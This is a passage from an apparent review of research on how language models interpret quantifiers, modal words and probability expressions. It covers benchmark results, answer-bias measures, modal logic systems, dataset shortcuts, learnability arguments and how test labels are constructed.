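The study shows which standard the models adopt by default, but not that reasoning models are worse at modals. The basic question was whether one statement "follows from" another, and there is a good case for the logical answer. The researchers also based the everyday labels on their knowledge of the literature, not on a survey of speakers. The result fits the finding by Kou and colleagues that thinking usually leads models to read "some" more literally. The models' weak response to the everyday instruction is more of a problem, because a user who asks for the ordinary meaning should get it.

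### "Probably" and the habit of giving one answer

"Probably" is stronger than "might" and weaker than "must". Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, treat a statement as probable if its probability is at least 50%. They tested ten patterns that they count as valid, such as the step from "probably" to "might", and three invalid ones:

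- from "might" to "probably";
- from "probably" to "certainly";
- from "probably A" and "probably B" to "probably both A and B".

"Ann will probably come to the party" and "Ben will probably come to the party" don't together imply "Ann and Ben will probably both come", though the inference is tempting. If each has a 60% chance of coming and they decide independently, the chance that both come is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%.

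The 14,320 prompts varied the names, the activities and the wording of the question. Each inference appeared with a plain question and a negated one, which reverses the correct answer. The 29 models included Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, but most were open models. The researchers turned reasoning off where they could and set the gpt-oss models to their lowest level, so the results concern answers given with little or no reasoning.

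| | Plain question | Negated question |
|---|---|---|
| Valid: "Ann will probably come." | Is it true that she might come? (yes) | Is it false that she might come? (no) |
| Invalid: "Ann might come." | Is it true that she will probably come? (no) | Is it false that she will probably come? (yes) |

This design can expose a model that gives the same answer to everything. Hasan and colleagues average the accuracy in the two cells where the label is "yes" and in the two where it is "no":

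Acc(Yes) = (valid plain + invalid negated) / 2

Acc(No) = (valid negated + invalid plain) / 2

The answer bias is the difference between these two averages, and the competence floor is the lower of them:

Bias = Acc(Yes) − Acc(No)

Floor = min(Acc(Yes), Acc(No))

A model that always answers "yes" has a bias of 1 and a floor of 0. One that guesses by coin toss has a bias of 0 and a floor of 0.5, and a perfect model has a bias of 0 and a floor of 1.

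The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, shows why the floor is useful. Its overall accuracy was 54.8%, which looks slightly better than guessing. Its accuracy in the four cells was 0.997 (valid plain), 0.160 (valid negated), 0.030 (invalid plain) and 0.878 (invalid negated), which gives:

Acc(Yes) = (0.997 + 0.878) / 2 = 0.938

Acc(No) = (0.160 + 0.030) / 2 = 0.095

Its bias is therefore 0.84 and its floor 0.095. The model answered "yes" to nearly everything, and about half of the labels were "yes".

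Only nine of the 29 models had a floor above 0.5. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, had the highest, at 0.675. Hasan and colleagues conclude that language models in general don't make these basic inferences consistently, and that much of what looks like reasoning may be answer bias.

### What the negated questions measure

The four cells tell a different story about the stronger models.

| Model | Valid, plain | Invalid, plain | Valid, negated | Invalid, negated | Floor |
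|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 98.0% | 76.1% | 37.2% | 0.675 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.4% | 64.8% | 63.6% | 49.1% | 0.642 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.3% | 82.7% | 70.8% | 37.4% | 0.594 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2% | 87.0% | 76.2% | 24.8% | 0.570 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 67.1% | 88.7% | 71.0% | 23.9% | 0.455 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 99.7% | 3.0% | 16.0% | 87.8% | 0.095 |

On plain questions, Gemma 4 31B accepted 97.7% of the valid inferences and rejected 98.0% of the invalid ones. A model that consistently favored "yes" or "no" could not do both. Its low minimum score comes from the negated questions, especially those about invalid inferences.

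Much of the error came from questions that began "Does it not follow that". Accuracy on these was 29.2% across all models, compared with 49% to 58% on the other negated wordings. In ordinary English, people ask "Does it not follow that she might come?" to invite agreement, and a person who replies "yes" means that it does follow, but the test counts that reply as wrong. A speaker who understood every inference and answered in the usual way would get all the "Does it follow" questions right and all the "Does it not follow" questions wrong, for a total of 50%. Gemma 4 31B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 50% on these two wordings combined, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 51%.

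Hasan and colleagues recognise this ambiguity and ran a further comparison to test its effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 78.5% of questions correctly when they used "incorrect" or "invalid", but only 17.5% when the same questions used "not correct" or "not valid". They think the ambiguous wording confused the models. But a score so far below 50% suggests a more systematic misreading, with Sonnet usually taking the question as a request for agreement.

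Some of the labels are also questionable. If we know only that Ann might come, we can't tell whether she will probably come. But the test's labeled answer to "Is it false that she will probably come?" is "yes". A model that doesn't call the statement false has made no logical error. The question "Is it invalid to conclude that she will probably come?" avoids this problem, because "yes" is right whenever the conclusion doesn't follow. On the questions that use "valid" and "invalid", Gemma 4 31B scored 100% after rounding, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 84%.

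The claim of answer bias is better supported for small models. When Hasan and colleagues recalculated the floor from the plain questions alone, only ten models exceeded 0.5. The other 19 were all open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Three were versions of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that had to answer here without reasoning.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had trouble on plain questions, accepting about a third of the invalid inferences. The content of some items may be part of the reason. When two people would each probably be at a party, Sonnet rejected the conclusion "probably both" in 96% of cases. When one person would probably attend an event and would probably give a presentation, it rejected that conclusion in only 56% of cases. If the presentation is part of the event, anyone who gives it also attends, so the chance of both equals the chance of the presentation and the conclusion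 is correct. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemma 4 31B rejected "probably both" in nearly every case with either wording, as the strict logical form requires.

Some of the patterns labelled valid are debatable too. One is the inference from "Ann will probably come" to "it is not probable that Ann won't come". If "probable" includes exactly 50%, both outcomes can be probable at once and the inference fails. When Hasan and colleagues repeated the analysis without this pattern and another debatable one, nine models still had a floor above 0.5.

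### Different logics for "must"

The rules for "probably" depend on a threshold. Those for "must" depend on which possible worlds count, so "must p" implies p when it concerns knowledge but not when it concerns duty. Modal logic, the formal study of such words, makes this choice explicit by assigning to each world a set of accessible worlds, the ones that count as possible from there. "Must p" is true at a world if p is true in every world accessible from it, and "might p" is true if p is true in at least one.

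A frame condition is a restriction on which worlds are accessible from which. Each condition in the table makes a further inference valid.

| Condition | What it requires | Inference it makes valid |
|---|---|---|
| Serial | Every world has access to at least one world. | "must p" yields "might p" |
| Reflexive | Every world has access to itself. | "must p" yields p |
| Symmetric | If world 1 has access to world 2, world 2 has access to world 1. | p yields "it must be that might p" |
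| Transitive | If world 1 has access to world 2, and world 2 to world 3, then world 1 has access to world 3. | "must p" yields "it must be that must p" |

Logicians name the resulting systems by letters. K puts no conditions on the access relation between worlds, D requires it to be serial, and T requires it to be reflexive. B adds symmetry to T, S4 adds transitivity to T, and S5 has all four conditions. D suits duties, since there should be some way of obeying the rules even if nobody does. T is the weakest of these systems that suits knowledge. In K, the step from "must p" to "might p" can fail. If a world has access to no worlds, "might p" is false there but "must p" is true, just as "all blocks on the table are red" is true of an empty table.

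*ModalBench*, a 2026 test, contains 1,500 problems in K, D, T, S4 and S5. With chain-of-thought prompts, the three models tested scored between 73% and 91% overall, but only 65% to 75% on K. The strongest model's best score, 95.9%, came without such a prompt. All three tended to reason as if S5 applied everywhere. In K, they much too often accepted the step from "might p" to "it must be that might p", which is valid in S5. K is the simplest system to define because it has no conditions, but solving problems in it requires rejecting familiar inferences that it doesn't license.

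Two of the three models did significantly better on problems written in ordinary language than on problems written in symbols, and Qwen3-235B scored 18.4 points higher. Errors on the symbolic problems may therefore be partly due to unfamiliar notation.

### Following a stated rule

A model can score well on such problems without using the stated conditions, because a fixed preference for one logic gets many answers right. *Same Formulas, Different Semantics* (Andrieu and Sileo, 2026) controls for this with pairs of problems that have the same premises and conclusion and differ only in one stated rule about the worlds, which changes the correct answer. Theorem-proving programs checked the answer labels.

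In one pair, the premise is that a signal is active and an alarm is sounding. The conclusion is that every accessible world has access in turn to a world where this holds. Every world has access to itself in both versions. If access is also symmetric, the conclusion follows, because any accessible world has access back to the starting point. If access is transitive instead, two worlds are enough to refute it:

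- World 1, where the signal and alarm are on, has access to itself and to world 2.
- World 2, where they are off, has access only to itself.

Both conditions of the second version hold, but from world 2 there is no way to reach a world where the signal and alarm are on.

Half of the pairs combine "must" with "every" and vary a rule about which objects exist. Suppose every object that exists here is verified in all accessible worlds. If no new objects can appear in those worlds, it follows that every object there is verified. If new objects can appear, some of them may be unverified.

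The main test has 160 pairs, and a model gets credit for a pair only if both answers are right. Random answers would score 25%, and a model that always applied the same logic would score 0%. The set is balanced so that a model that read the rule but not the formula would score at most 50%.

| Model | Both answers right |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, direct | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, direct | 4.4% |
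| GPT-5.6 Luna, direct | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, direct | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, direct | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning on | 88.1% |

The two DeepSeek models scored far below random guessing because they usually gave the same answer to both problems in a pair. Turning on reasoning raised DeepSeek V4 Flash from 4.4% to 88.1% with the prompts unchanged. Claude Sonnet 5's score is an underestimate because some of its replies had no readable answer. It was right on 89.7% of the pairs where both answers were readable.

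GPT-5.6 Luna also improved, rising from 18.2% to 63.7% with a medium amount of reasoning on a larger set of 400 pairs about access between worlds. A short written explanation may help less. In a pilot with 50 pairs, the older GPT-4.1 wrote up to five sentences before answering and got 30% right, while DeepSeek V4 Flash with reasoning got 86%. Other differences between the two models could also explain the gap. One of GPT-4.1's explanations relied on the fact that each world has access to itself, but the step it was meant to justify required transitivity.

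Andrieu and Sileo also removed the rules from the prompts to see which logic the models use by default. The models' answers mostly fitted weak systems such as T or K, whereas *ModalBench* found a bias towards S5. The two tests used different models and problems, so it is unclear whether language models share a default.

The paired test measures whether a model can adopt an unfamiliar rule and reason from it, which readers of ordinary "must" rarely have to do. A low direct score is therefore weak evidence that a model would misread "the tenant must pay by Friday". But the effect of reasoning is strong evidence that the direct scores reported by Holliday and colleagues and by Hasan and colleagues don't show how well a model does when it reasons before answering.

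### How likely is "likely"?

A model can draw every inference with "probably" correctly and still mislead a reader who takes the word to mean a different percentage. People themselves vary. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) gives these medians from an earlier survey:

| Expression | Median |
|---|---|
| almost certain | 95% |
| likely | 70% |
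| probably | 70% |
| about even | 50% |
| probably not | 25% |
| unlikely | 20% |
| little chance | 10% |

Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, compared the probabilities that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 123 people assigned to 17 expressions such as "likely". GPT-4's estimates differed significantly from people's on 12 of them and GPT-3.5's on 11. The median estimates of GPT-4 and people were 15 percentage points apart for "likely" and 10 apart for "unlikely", but the same for "almost certain" and "about even". In *'Probably' doesn't mean the same thing to your AI*, Kejriwal (2026) illustrates the danger of such differences with a model that uses "likely" to mean 80% while the reader takes it to mean about 65%. He adds that people and models differ sharply on "maybe".

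Newer models rank expressions of probability in the same order as people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to assign each of 11 expressions a probability from 0 to 100%. They compared the answers with averages from 20 earlier studies of people. The largest gap was for "possible", which models put at about 51% on average and people at about 37%.

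The human average of 37% for "possible" is misleading, however, because people interpret the word in two ways. Some take it to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near 50%, so few people may mean 37%. The models' figure is close to the second group's. The same split may explain why several of the larger models gave more varied numbers for "possible" when they had to explain their answer.

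Apart from fixed points such as "impossible" and "even chance", models generally gave higher numbers than people, for "unlikely" as well as "likely". If a model writes that side effects are unlikely, a patient who takes "unlikely" to mean a lower percentage than the model does will underestimate the risk. The models' numbers were also more symmetrical, with averages for "likely" and "unlikely" that add up to about 96, compared with 85 for people. Asking for an explanation made most models' answers more stable, but the numbers were still higher than people's.

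These numbers show how models interpret a word, but a model might choose its own words differently. So Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number, asked for a fitting word, and then asked separately what number that word represents. On average, GPT-5.5's second number was within 4.5 points of the original, and Claude Opus 4.5's was within 6.6. Four small models, including GPT-5.4 nano and Mistral 7B, were off by more than 26 points, which is worse than the average error of 25 they would have gotten by answering "50" every time.

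## Why models make these errors

A model that infers "all of the blocks are red" from "some of the blocks are red" could be making the error for several reasons. It may have learned to treat similar sentences as equivalent, or it may never have learned what "all" means. It may expect blocks in a set to match, prefer the answer "yes", or need more reasoning steps than an immediate answer allows. Each of these causes would lead to different errors on other questions.

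### Shortcuts in the training labels

A model fine-tuned on labelled pairs can learn any pattern that predicts the label, even if it is unrelated to meaning. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises needed to work out the correct label. The classifier still chose the right label for 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI. Always choosing the most common label would score about 35%.

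The clues come from the habits of the workers who wrote the hypotheses. To write an entailed sentence quickly, many replaced an exact number with "some" or "at least", and to write a contradiction they added a negation. The researchers measured how strongly each word goes with each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

In MultiNLI, certain words occur with a particular label more often than chance would predict. "Some" was the strongest clue to "entailment", "many" was among the strongest clues to "neutral", and "no", "never" and "nothing" were clues to "contradiction". A model can therefore get the inference from "all" to "some" right just by detecting "some" in the hypothesis.

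The link between negation words and contradiction seems to come from crowd workers writing the hypotheses. It disappeared when *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2018) made hypotheses by converting questions and answers about films. It remains in SNLI, where *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the main clues to contradiction for a model given only the hypotheses. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) counts only 1,521 entailments with a negation word among 206,175 MultiNLI training pairs. A model trained on those pairs gets few examples of inferences like the one from "no dogs bark" to "no small dogs bark".

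Gururangan and colleagues also tested three NLI models that saw both the premise and the hypothesis. The best scored 93.4% on the SNLI items that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right and 72.7% on the rest. The second score is still far above chance, so the model had learned more than the clues in the hypothesis.

Word overlap is a clue that does involve the premise. In SNLI, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise for 8.8% of entailments but only 0.2% of the other pairs. If the three labels are equally common, about 96% of such hypotheses are entailments, so a model has good reason to rely on overlap. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS to detect three versions of this shortcut. All three would produce errors with quantifiers and uncertain events:

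| Shortcut | What it treats as entailed | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made of the premise's words | "Ann allegedly left", so "Ann left" |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of the premise's words | "Some of the patients improved", so "the patients improved" |
| Constituent | any complete clause in the premise | "If Ann left, the office is empty", so "Ann left" |

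The same thing happens with the premise "some of the blocks are red" and the hypothesis "all of the blocks are red". Five of the six words are the same and in the same order, so a model that relies on word overlap chooses "entailment", although the correct label is "neutral". If we swap the premise and the hypothesis, the overlap doesn't change, so the model still chooses "entailment", which is now correct.

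McCoy and colleagues found that models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, did very poorly on HANS. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that a small version of BERT scored 84.6% on MultiNLI but only 9.5% on the HANS items where lexical overlap suggests the wrong answer. HANS has two labels, so guessing would score 50%. A training method that finds shortcuts and discounts them raised the score to 54.3%, but with a spread of about 19 points.

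Overlap doesn't explain all of BERT's errors. BERT was wrong on nearly all of Geiger and colleagues' pairs such as "not holding plants" and "not holding flowers", even though the overlap is the same in both directions. Overlap also makes the wrong prediction for the small vision-language models that read a description of 20 red blocks and denied that all of them were red.

Labelled NLI pairs don't make up most of chat models' training data, so they are a less likely source of these models' errors. But chat models can still learn to rely on overlap in other ways, such as from solved examples in the prompt, according to the survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024).

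### Changing the words but not the logic

If a model relies on familiar wording, rewording a problem should change its answers even when the logic stays the same. Jiang, Xie and colleagues tested this in *A Peek into Token Bias* (2024) with 200 invalid syllogisms modelled on a well-known example: "All roses are flowers. Some flowers fade quickly. Therefore some roses fade quickly." For the reworded version, they changed "all roses" to "roses" and "some" to "a subset of". The table shows how many answers changed when the models got the question with no further instructions.

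| Model | Right only with the original wording | Right only with the new wording |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 48 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 37 | 6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 33 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0 | 10 |

A model that responds only to the logic should have about the same number in both counts. Jiang and colleagues conclude that most of the models rely on the familiar "all, some, some" pattern. But the drop was significant in only 23 of the 54 combinations of model and prompt, and three of the nine models never showed it.

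The correct answer was "no" every time, so the new wording may have made some models readier to answer "yes" without changing how well they tell valid arguments from invalid ones. Adding valid syllogisms would have settled this. "Roses are flowers" is also a generic, so it doesn't mean quite the same as "all roses are flowers", although the conclusion follows from neither.

Changing a name in the prompt also affected the models' answers. The researchers tested this with a different fallacy, in which people judge "A and B" to be more likely than A alone. The classic example is a 1983 puzzle about a woman called Linda. The researchers included this puzzle and its solution in the prompt, then changed "Linda" to "Bob". Of 500 new problems, GPT-4 Turbo solved 110 only with the "Linda" example and 13 only with the "Bob" example. GPT-4o showed no such difference unless the prompt also asked for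 step-by-step reasoning. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the results show that wording affected their answers, not that they had no grasp of the logic.

### Can a model learn "every" from text?

A more radical explanation is that no amount of text can teach a model what "every" means. Asher, Bhar and colleagues (2023), in *Limits for learning with Language Models*, present this as a mathematical proof. In outline, it goes as follows:

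1. To know what "every" means, a model must be able to judge "every object is blue" for a list of any length, even an infinite one. For a finite list, "and" could do the same work as "every".
2. A model trains on finite texts, and calculates the probability of a longer text by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words.
3. The probability of a text therefore falls as the text gets longer, and eventually drops below any fixed threshold.
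4. A model has learned a concept only if, after a finite amount of training, it keeps the texts that fit the concept above some threshold and all others below it.
5. At some length, even a list of nothing but blue objects falls below the threshold, so the model has not learned "every".
6. The definition of entailment itself relies on "every", so the model cannot learn entailment either.

The definition of learning in step 4 is open to challenge. Suppose a model reads that every object is blue and then gives "blue" a probability of 0.999 for each new object. The probability that it lists 10,000 blue objects in a row is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.00005. The model therefore fails to meet the definition, though it makes only one error in a thousand. It could also still judge whether everything on a long list is blue, because that requires a high probability only for the right answer.

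Asher and colleagues give a second version of the proof that doesn't rely on falling probabilities. It assumes that the model starts with no preference between possible rules. After a thousand blue objects, "every object is blue" and "the first thousand objects are blue" fit the evidence equally well. But a person with no preference for simpler rules couldn't learn "every" from examples either. The researchers acknowledge that their results depend on assumptions about learning and that they did not examine ways to narrow down the possible rules.

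Most uses of "every" also concern a finite group, such as the blocks on a table or the patients in a trial. Asher and colleagues reply that each model has a limit even for finite lists. But their proof doesn't establish where that limit is, and a limit of a million objects would hardly matter to someone reading a medical report.

In their experiments, models failed at much shorter lengths. They fine-tuned BERT-large and RoBERTa-large to answer questions, gave them texts such as "My car is blue. My house is blue", and asked whether everything was blue.

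| Model | Objects per text | Right when everything was blue | Right when one object was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 2 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 2 to 10 | 9 of 9 | 4 of 53 |

A proof about unlimited lists cannot explain a failure with two objects. Always answering "yes" would produce almost the same results, so a preference for "yes" explains the failure better. Madusanka and colleagues' fine-tuned Flan-T5, also a fairly small model, usually judged "all" correctly on lists of eight or more people.

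The researchers also report single exchanges with ChatGPT from January 2023, which they call anecdotal. In one, a shirt had pictures of blue bears, blue snails and other blue things, along with fifteen hearts whose colour was not stated. ChatGPT answered that everything on the shirt was blue. A reader who assumed that the hearts matched the rest could make the same error about "everything".

### What text reveals about entailment

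There is also a mathematical argument on the other side. Speakers try not to waste words, so the sentences they leave out carry information about meaning. Someone who has said "I have two cats" is unlikely to add "I have a cat", because the first sentence entails the second. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, prove that if all speakers are informative and concise in this way, a sentence x entails a sentence y exactly when

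p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

Here p(xy) is the probability of a text that begins with x followed by y, and $ marks the end of a text. The left side compares adding y after x with stopping after x. The right side compares saying y twice with saying it once. The two sides are equal when y is as redundant after x as it is after itself.

Let x be "all of the blocks are red" and y be "some of the blocks are red". After x, y adds nothing, so the two sides are equal. If we swap the sentences, "all of the blocks are red" adds something after "some of the blocks are red", so the left side is larger. The statistics of an ideal text collection would therefore show that "all" entails "some" but not the reverse.

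The test is harder to apply to real text. Merrill and colleagues estimate that applying it by counting sentences would require about 10^10 sentences if they are four words long, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and about 10^17 if they are ten words long. A neural network could do better by generalising from similar sentences, but people so rarely say the same sentence twice in a row that training puts little pressure on the network to estimate p(yy) accurately.

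*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tried the test on models from GPT-2 to Llama 2 70B. The models' probabilities distinguished entailments from other pairs better than chance, and on general test sets better models did so more accurately. But for most kinds of sentence, including pairs with "all" and "some", the test gave the reverse of the expected result, because entailed sentences were more likely than the theory predicts.

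The researchers explain their results by arguing that people repeat themselves more than the theory assumes. In samples of books, news and reviews, they found sentences that the preceding text already entailed, mostly repetitions for emphasis and closing summaries. For example, one restaurant reviewer listed several faults in the oysters and then added that they were disappointing. Another possible reason is that an entailed sentence usually shares its topic and many of its words with the premise, which raises its probability regardless of its meaning. The results therefore show that models learn something related to entailment from next-word prediction, but this may partly be the overlap shortcut again.

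### Exact and vague quantifiers

In *Are LLMs Models of Distributional Semantics?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that models are better at exact quantifiers such as "more than half" than at vague ones such as "many". If models learned only how people use words, they should be better at the vague ones, whose meaning depends on usage. The researchers asked questions such as whether many balls are yellow if 234 out of 500 are. The totals ranged from 10 to 1,000, and the quantifiers were "many", "few", "more than half" and "less than half". For each quantifier, the researchers located the share at which most answers changed between "no" and "yes".

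The models, which included GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered directly. Their thresholds were closer to the human participants' for the exact quantifiers than for the vague ones. The only exceptions were the small models without instruction training, which scored little better than the worst possible on either kind.

This is evidence against the idea that models trained on text can't handle exact quantifiers. It is weaker evidence that the models understood "many" poorly, since "many" has no fixed threshold. As the total rose, the models tended to accept a smaller share as "many", while people's thresholds stayed about the same. But "many" can mean a large number rather than a large share. Someone might reasonably call 300 yellow balls out of 1,000 "many", but not 3 out of 10.

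### When familiar facts outweigh a small word

A model may encode the meaning of a quantifier or modal correctly and still answer according to what is true or typical in its training data. If so, it should make more errors when real-world facts suggest the wrong answer, and far fewer when the names are invented. The belief effects in syllogisms fit this explanation, as do BERT's predictions about insects and GPT-3's preference for "mail" after "few postmen carry".

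Jiang and colleagues' results on the "A and B" fallacy fit this explanation too. In one example, Michelle is hungry and finds her refrigerator empty. The model has to choose whether she is more likely to buy food, or to buy food for some plausible reason. The second option can't be more likely, since it includes the first. When the researchers replaced the added details in 400 such problems with irrelevant ones, GPT-4o switched from wrong to right in 360 cases and from right to wrong in only five. But an irrelevant detail also makes the wrong option sound absurd, so the model could reject it without knowing the rule. With three solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4o was almost perfect on both versions.

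The same study tested whether models are more likely to accept a premise attributed to a reputable source, such as a news agency or a university. Across all models and prompts, naming such sources significantly lowered accuracy in 16 of the 54 combinations and raised it in 20. A general tendency to trust authority can't explain both effects, although GPT-4o did accept more invalid syllogisms when the premises named these sources.

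Belief also can't explain errors about things on which a model has no prior information. Models in 2024 still turned "might have" into "did" for the invented Zogloxians, and Holliday and colleagues found much the same errors with nonsense words as with ordinary ones. Models also have no stored facts about how many of 20 imaginary blocks are red. When a summary broadens the result of a new trial, the model may have no information about the drug beyond the source.

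### A preference for one answer

Some models favour one answer whatever the question. Such a model should score high when that answer is correct and low when it isn't, and its scores should reverse when the question is negated. BERT-large's answers about blue objects fit the first two predictions perfectly, and the smallest Qwen3 model came close to fitting all three on questions about "probably". PaLM 2 similarly avoids answering "nothing follows".

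A model's preference for one answer can depend on a single word. The vision-language models, for example, favoured "no" only when the question contained "all". The preference can also change with the instructions, as ChatGPT's did when it was told to reason step by step about "I hope" and similar expressions.

Answer preference is a useful description but an incomplete explanation, because it doesn't account for where the preference comes from. Word overlap, for example, could produce a preference on a test where every hypothesis repeats the premise. Answer preference also doesn't apply to errors in free text, since a model that changes "may" to "is" in a paraphrase isn't choosing between "yes" and "no". And it doesn't fit Gemma 4 31B's nearly perfect answers to plain questions about "probably".

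### Too little computation before the answer

A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of computation it can do before an immediate answer. Writing out its reasoning allows more steps, because the model can use each token it has written when it computes the next. If too few steps cause the errors, the errors should become more common as inferences get longer and less common when the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

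The strongest evidence comes from problems with a stated rule about possible worlds, where turning on reasoning greatly improved DeepSeek V4 Flash's score. The fine-tuned LLaMA model's falling accuracy on longer chains of "all" premises also fits. Even text that adds no new content may help. Merrill, Wu and colleagues detected entailment more accurately when they repeated the first sentence several times before measuring probabilities, and their later analysis suggested that the extra tokens themselves were the reason.

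Qwen3-VL models of similar size answered the red-block questions correctly without written steps, so a lack of steps is a poor explanation for the small models' failures. In older chat models, asking for written steps often didn't help. When asked for them, GPT-4 Turbo got 60 of Jiang and colleagues' syllogisms right only in the original wording, compared with 33 when it wasn't asked.

More steps also help little if the model applies the wrong method. When Jiang and colleagues named the fallacy and explained how to avoid it, GPT-4 Turbo solved 420 of 800 problems that it had got wrong with a step-by-step request alone, and got only four wrong that it had previously solved. This could mean the model had enough room to reason but didn't recognise the type of problem. However, every problem contained a fallacy, so the hint came close to giving away the answer.

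### Which explanation fits which error

No single explanation covers all the errors. For each type of error, the table lists the explanation that fits best and an experiment that could prove it wrong.

| Error | Best match | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A fine-tuned encoder drops "some" or "if" | word overlap | Reword the hypothesis, for example "Ann departed" for "Ann left". The error should become rarer. |
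| A model accepts an invalid syllogism with a true conclusion | belief | Replace the familiar terms with invented ones. The error should become rarer. |
| A small model denies that all of 20 red blocks are red | answer preference | Ask whether any block is not red. The model should now wrongly deny that none is an exception, if its preference is for "no" to "all" rather than for "no" itself. |
| A model ignores a stated rule about possible worlds | too little computation | Compare written reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length. Both should help. |
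| A chat model turns "might have" into "did" | unclear | Vary the overlap, the familiarity of the names and the form of the answer separately. |
| A summary turns "some patients" into a generic | none of the five | Ask the model directly whether the source supports its own summary. |

The clearest version of the test for the red blocks is to ask "Is it false that all of the blocks are red?" The correct answer is "no", so a model that simply prefers "no" will now be right, while one that has misunderstood "all" will answer "yes" and be wrong again.

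Several explanations predict the "might have" errors, so separating them requires a combined experiment. Researchers could give a model the sentence "The Zogloxians might have fought for women's rights" and ask whether the Zogloxians fought for women's rights. They could then replace the Zogloxians with a real group, reword the question so that it shares few words with the text, and allow "possibly" as an answer. If the error depends on word overlap, rewording should reduce it for both real and invented groups. If it depends on belief, only changing the group should affect it. If it disappears when "possibly" is available, the model interpreted "might" correctly and the answer format caused the error. Testing every combination with reasoning on and off would show whether extra computation reduces errors from any of these causes or helps only with long inferences.

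Changes in a model's answers can fit two explanations equally well. For example, a model that ignores "not" may give the same answer that a shortcut would produce. Swapping internal vectors, as Geiger and colleagues did with BERT, can help distinguish the explanations. If replacing the vector for "some" with the one for "all" doesn't change the model's answer, but changing the number of words the premise and hypothesis share does, word overlap is the better explanation.

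## How a test of these inferences is built and scored

Experiments like these can separate one cause of error from another only if the test's answers, called gold labels, are right. A designer can take these labels from logic, experts, a vote among annotators or a theorem-proving program. Labels from all four sources would normally mark the step from "some of the blocks are red" to "all of the blocks are red" as invalid, but they can differ on the step to "not all of the blocks are red" and on any sentence with two readings.

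### Where the correct answer comes from

"Every attendee went to an event" is such a sentence. On the separate-events reading, each attendee went to at least one event, and different people may have gone to different ones. On the shared-event reading, there was one event that everybody went to. Logicians write the two readings like this, with ∀ for "for every", ∃ for "there is", → for "if … then" and ∧ for "and":

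- separate events: ∀x (attendee(x) → ∃y (event(y) ∧ went(x, y)))
- shared event: ∃y (event(y) ∧ ∀x (attendee(x) → went(x, y)))

If Ann went only to the talk and Ben only to the dinner, the separate-events formula is true and the shared-event formula is false. Linguists call this a scope ambiguity because the two readings differ in which quantifier takes scope over the other.

| Source of the label | "Some of the blocks are red", so "not all of them are" | "Every attendee went to an event", so "they all went to the same one" |
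|---|---|---|
| Logic | neutral | neutral for separate events, entailment for a shared event |
| Experts | one label, or one for each reading | one label, or one for each reading |
| Majority of annotators | entailment, if most of them draw the implicature | depends on the kind of event |
| Automated prover | neutral, if its formula for "some" means "at least one" | depends on the formula it receives |

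A theorem prover makes no logical errors, but it works on formulas, so someone first has to decide which formula each sentence stands for. If they choose the wrong formula, the label can be wrong even though the proof is valid.

Experts can record both readings of an ambiguous sentence as separate problems, but a model that always gives the same answer to the same text will then get at least one wrong. This happens in FraCaS, a set of 346 problems from a European research project of the mid-1990s, which MacCartney later converted into machine-readable form in *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*. The sentence "Every representative and client was at the meeting" appears twice, each time with the question whether every representative was there. The answer is "Yes, on one reading" if the sentence is about every representative and every client, and "Don't know, on one reading" if it is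 about people who are both.

The conversion added another conflict, between two of the six problems that begin with "Just one accountant attended the meeting". The experts answered "Yes" when asked whether any accountants attended, but "No, just one" when asked whether some accountants attended. MacCartney had to replace "any" with "some" to turn the questions into statements, so both problems now have the hypothesis "Some accountants attended the meeting", labelled "yes" in one and "no" in the other. By the set definition of "some", "yes" is correct. The experts' "no" presumably reflects the plural "accountants", which suggests more than one.

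Majority labels depend on what people know about the world. *Scope Ambiguities in Large Language Models* (Kamath, Schuster and colleagues, 2024) compares "Every conference attendee ate a Big Mac" with "Every conference attendee attended a networking event". The grammar is the same, but people assume that each attendee ate a different burger and that they all attended the same event. The researchers showed people such sentences, each paired with two statements, one for each reading, and used the majority's choice as the gold label. They dropped sentences on which fewer than 75% agreed, which left 153.

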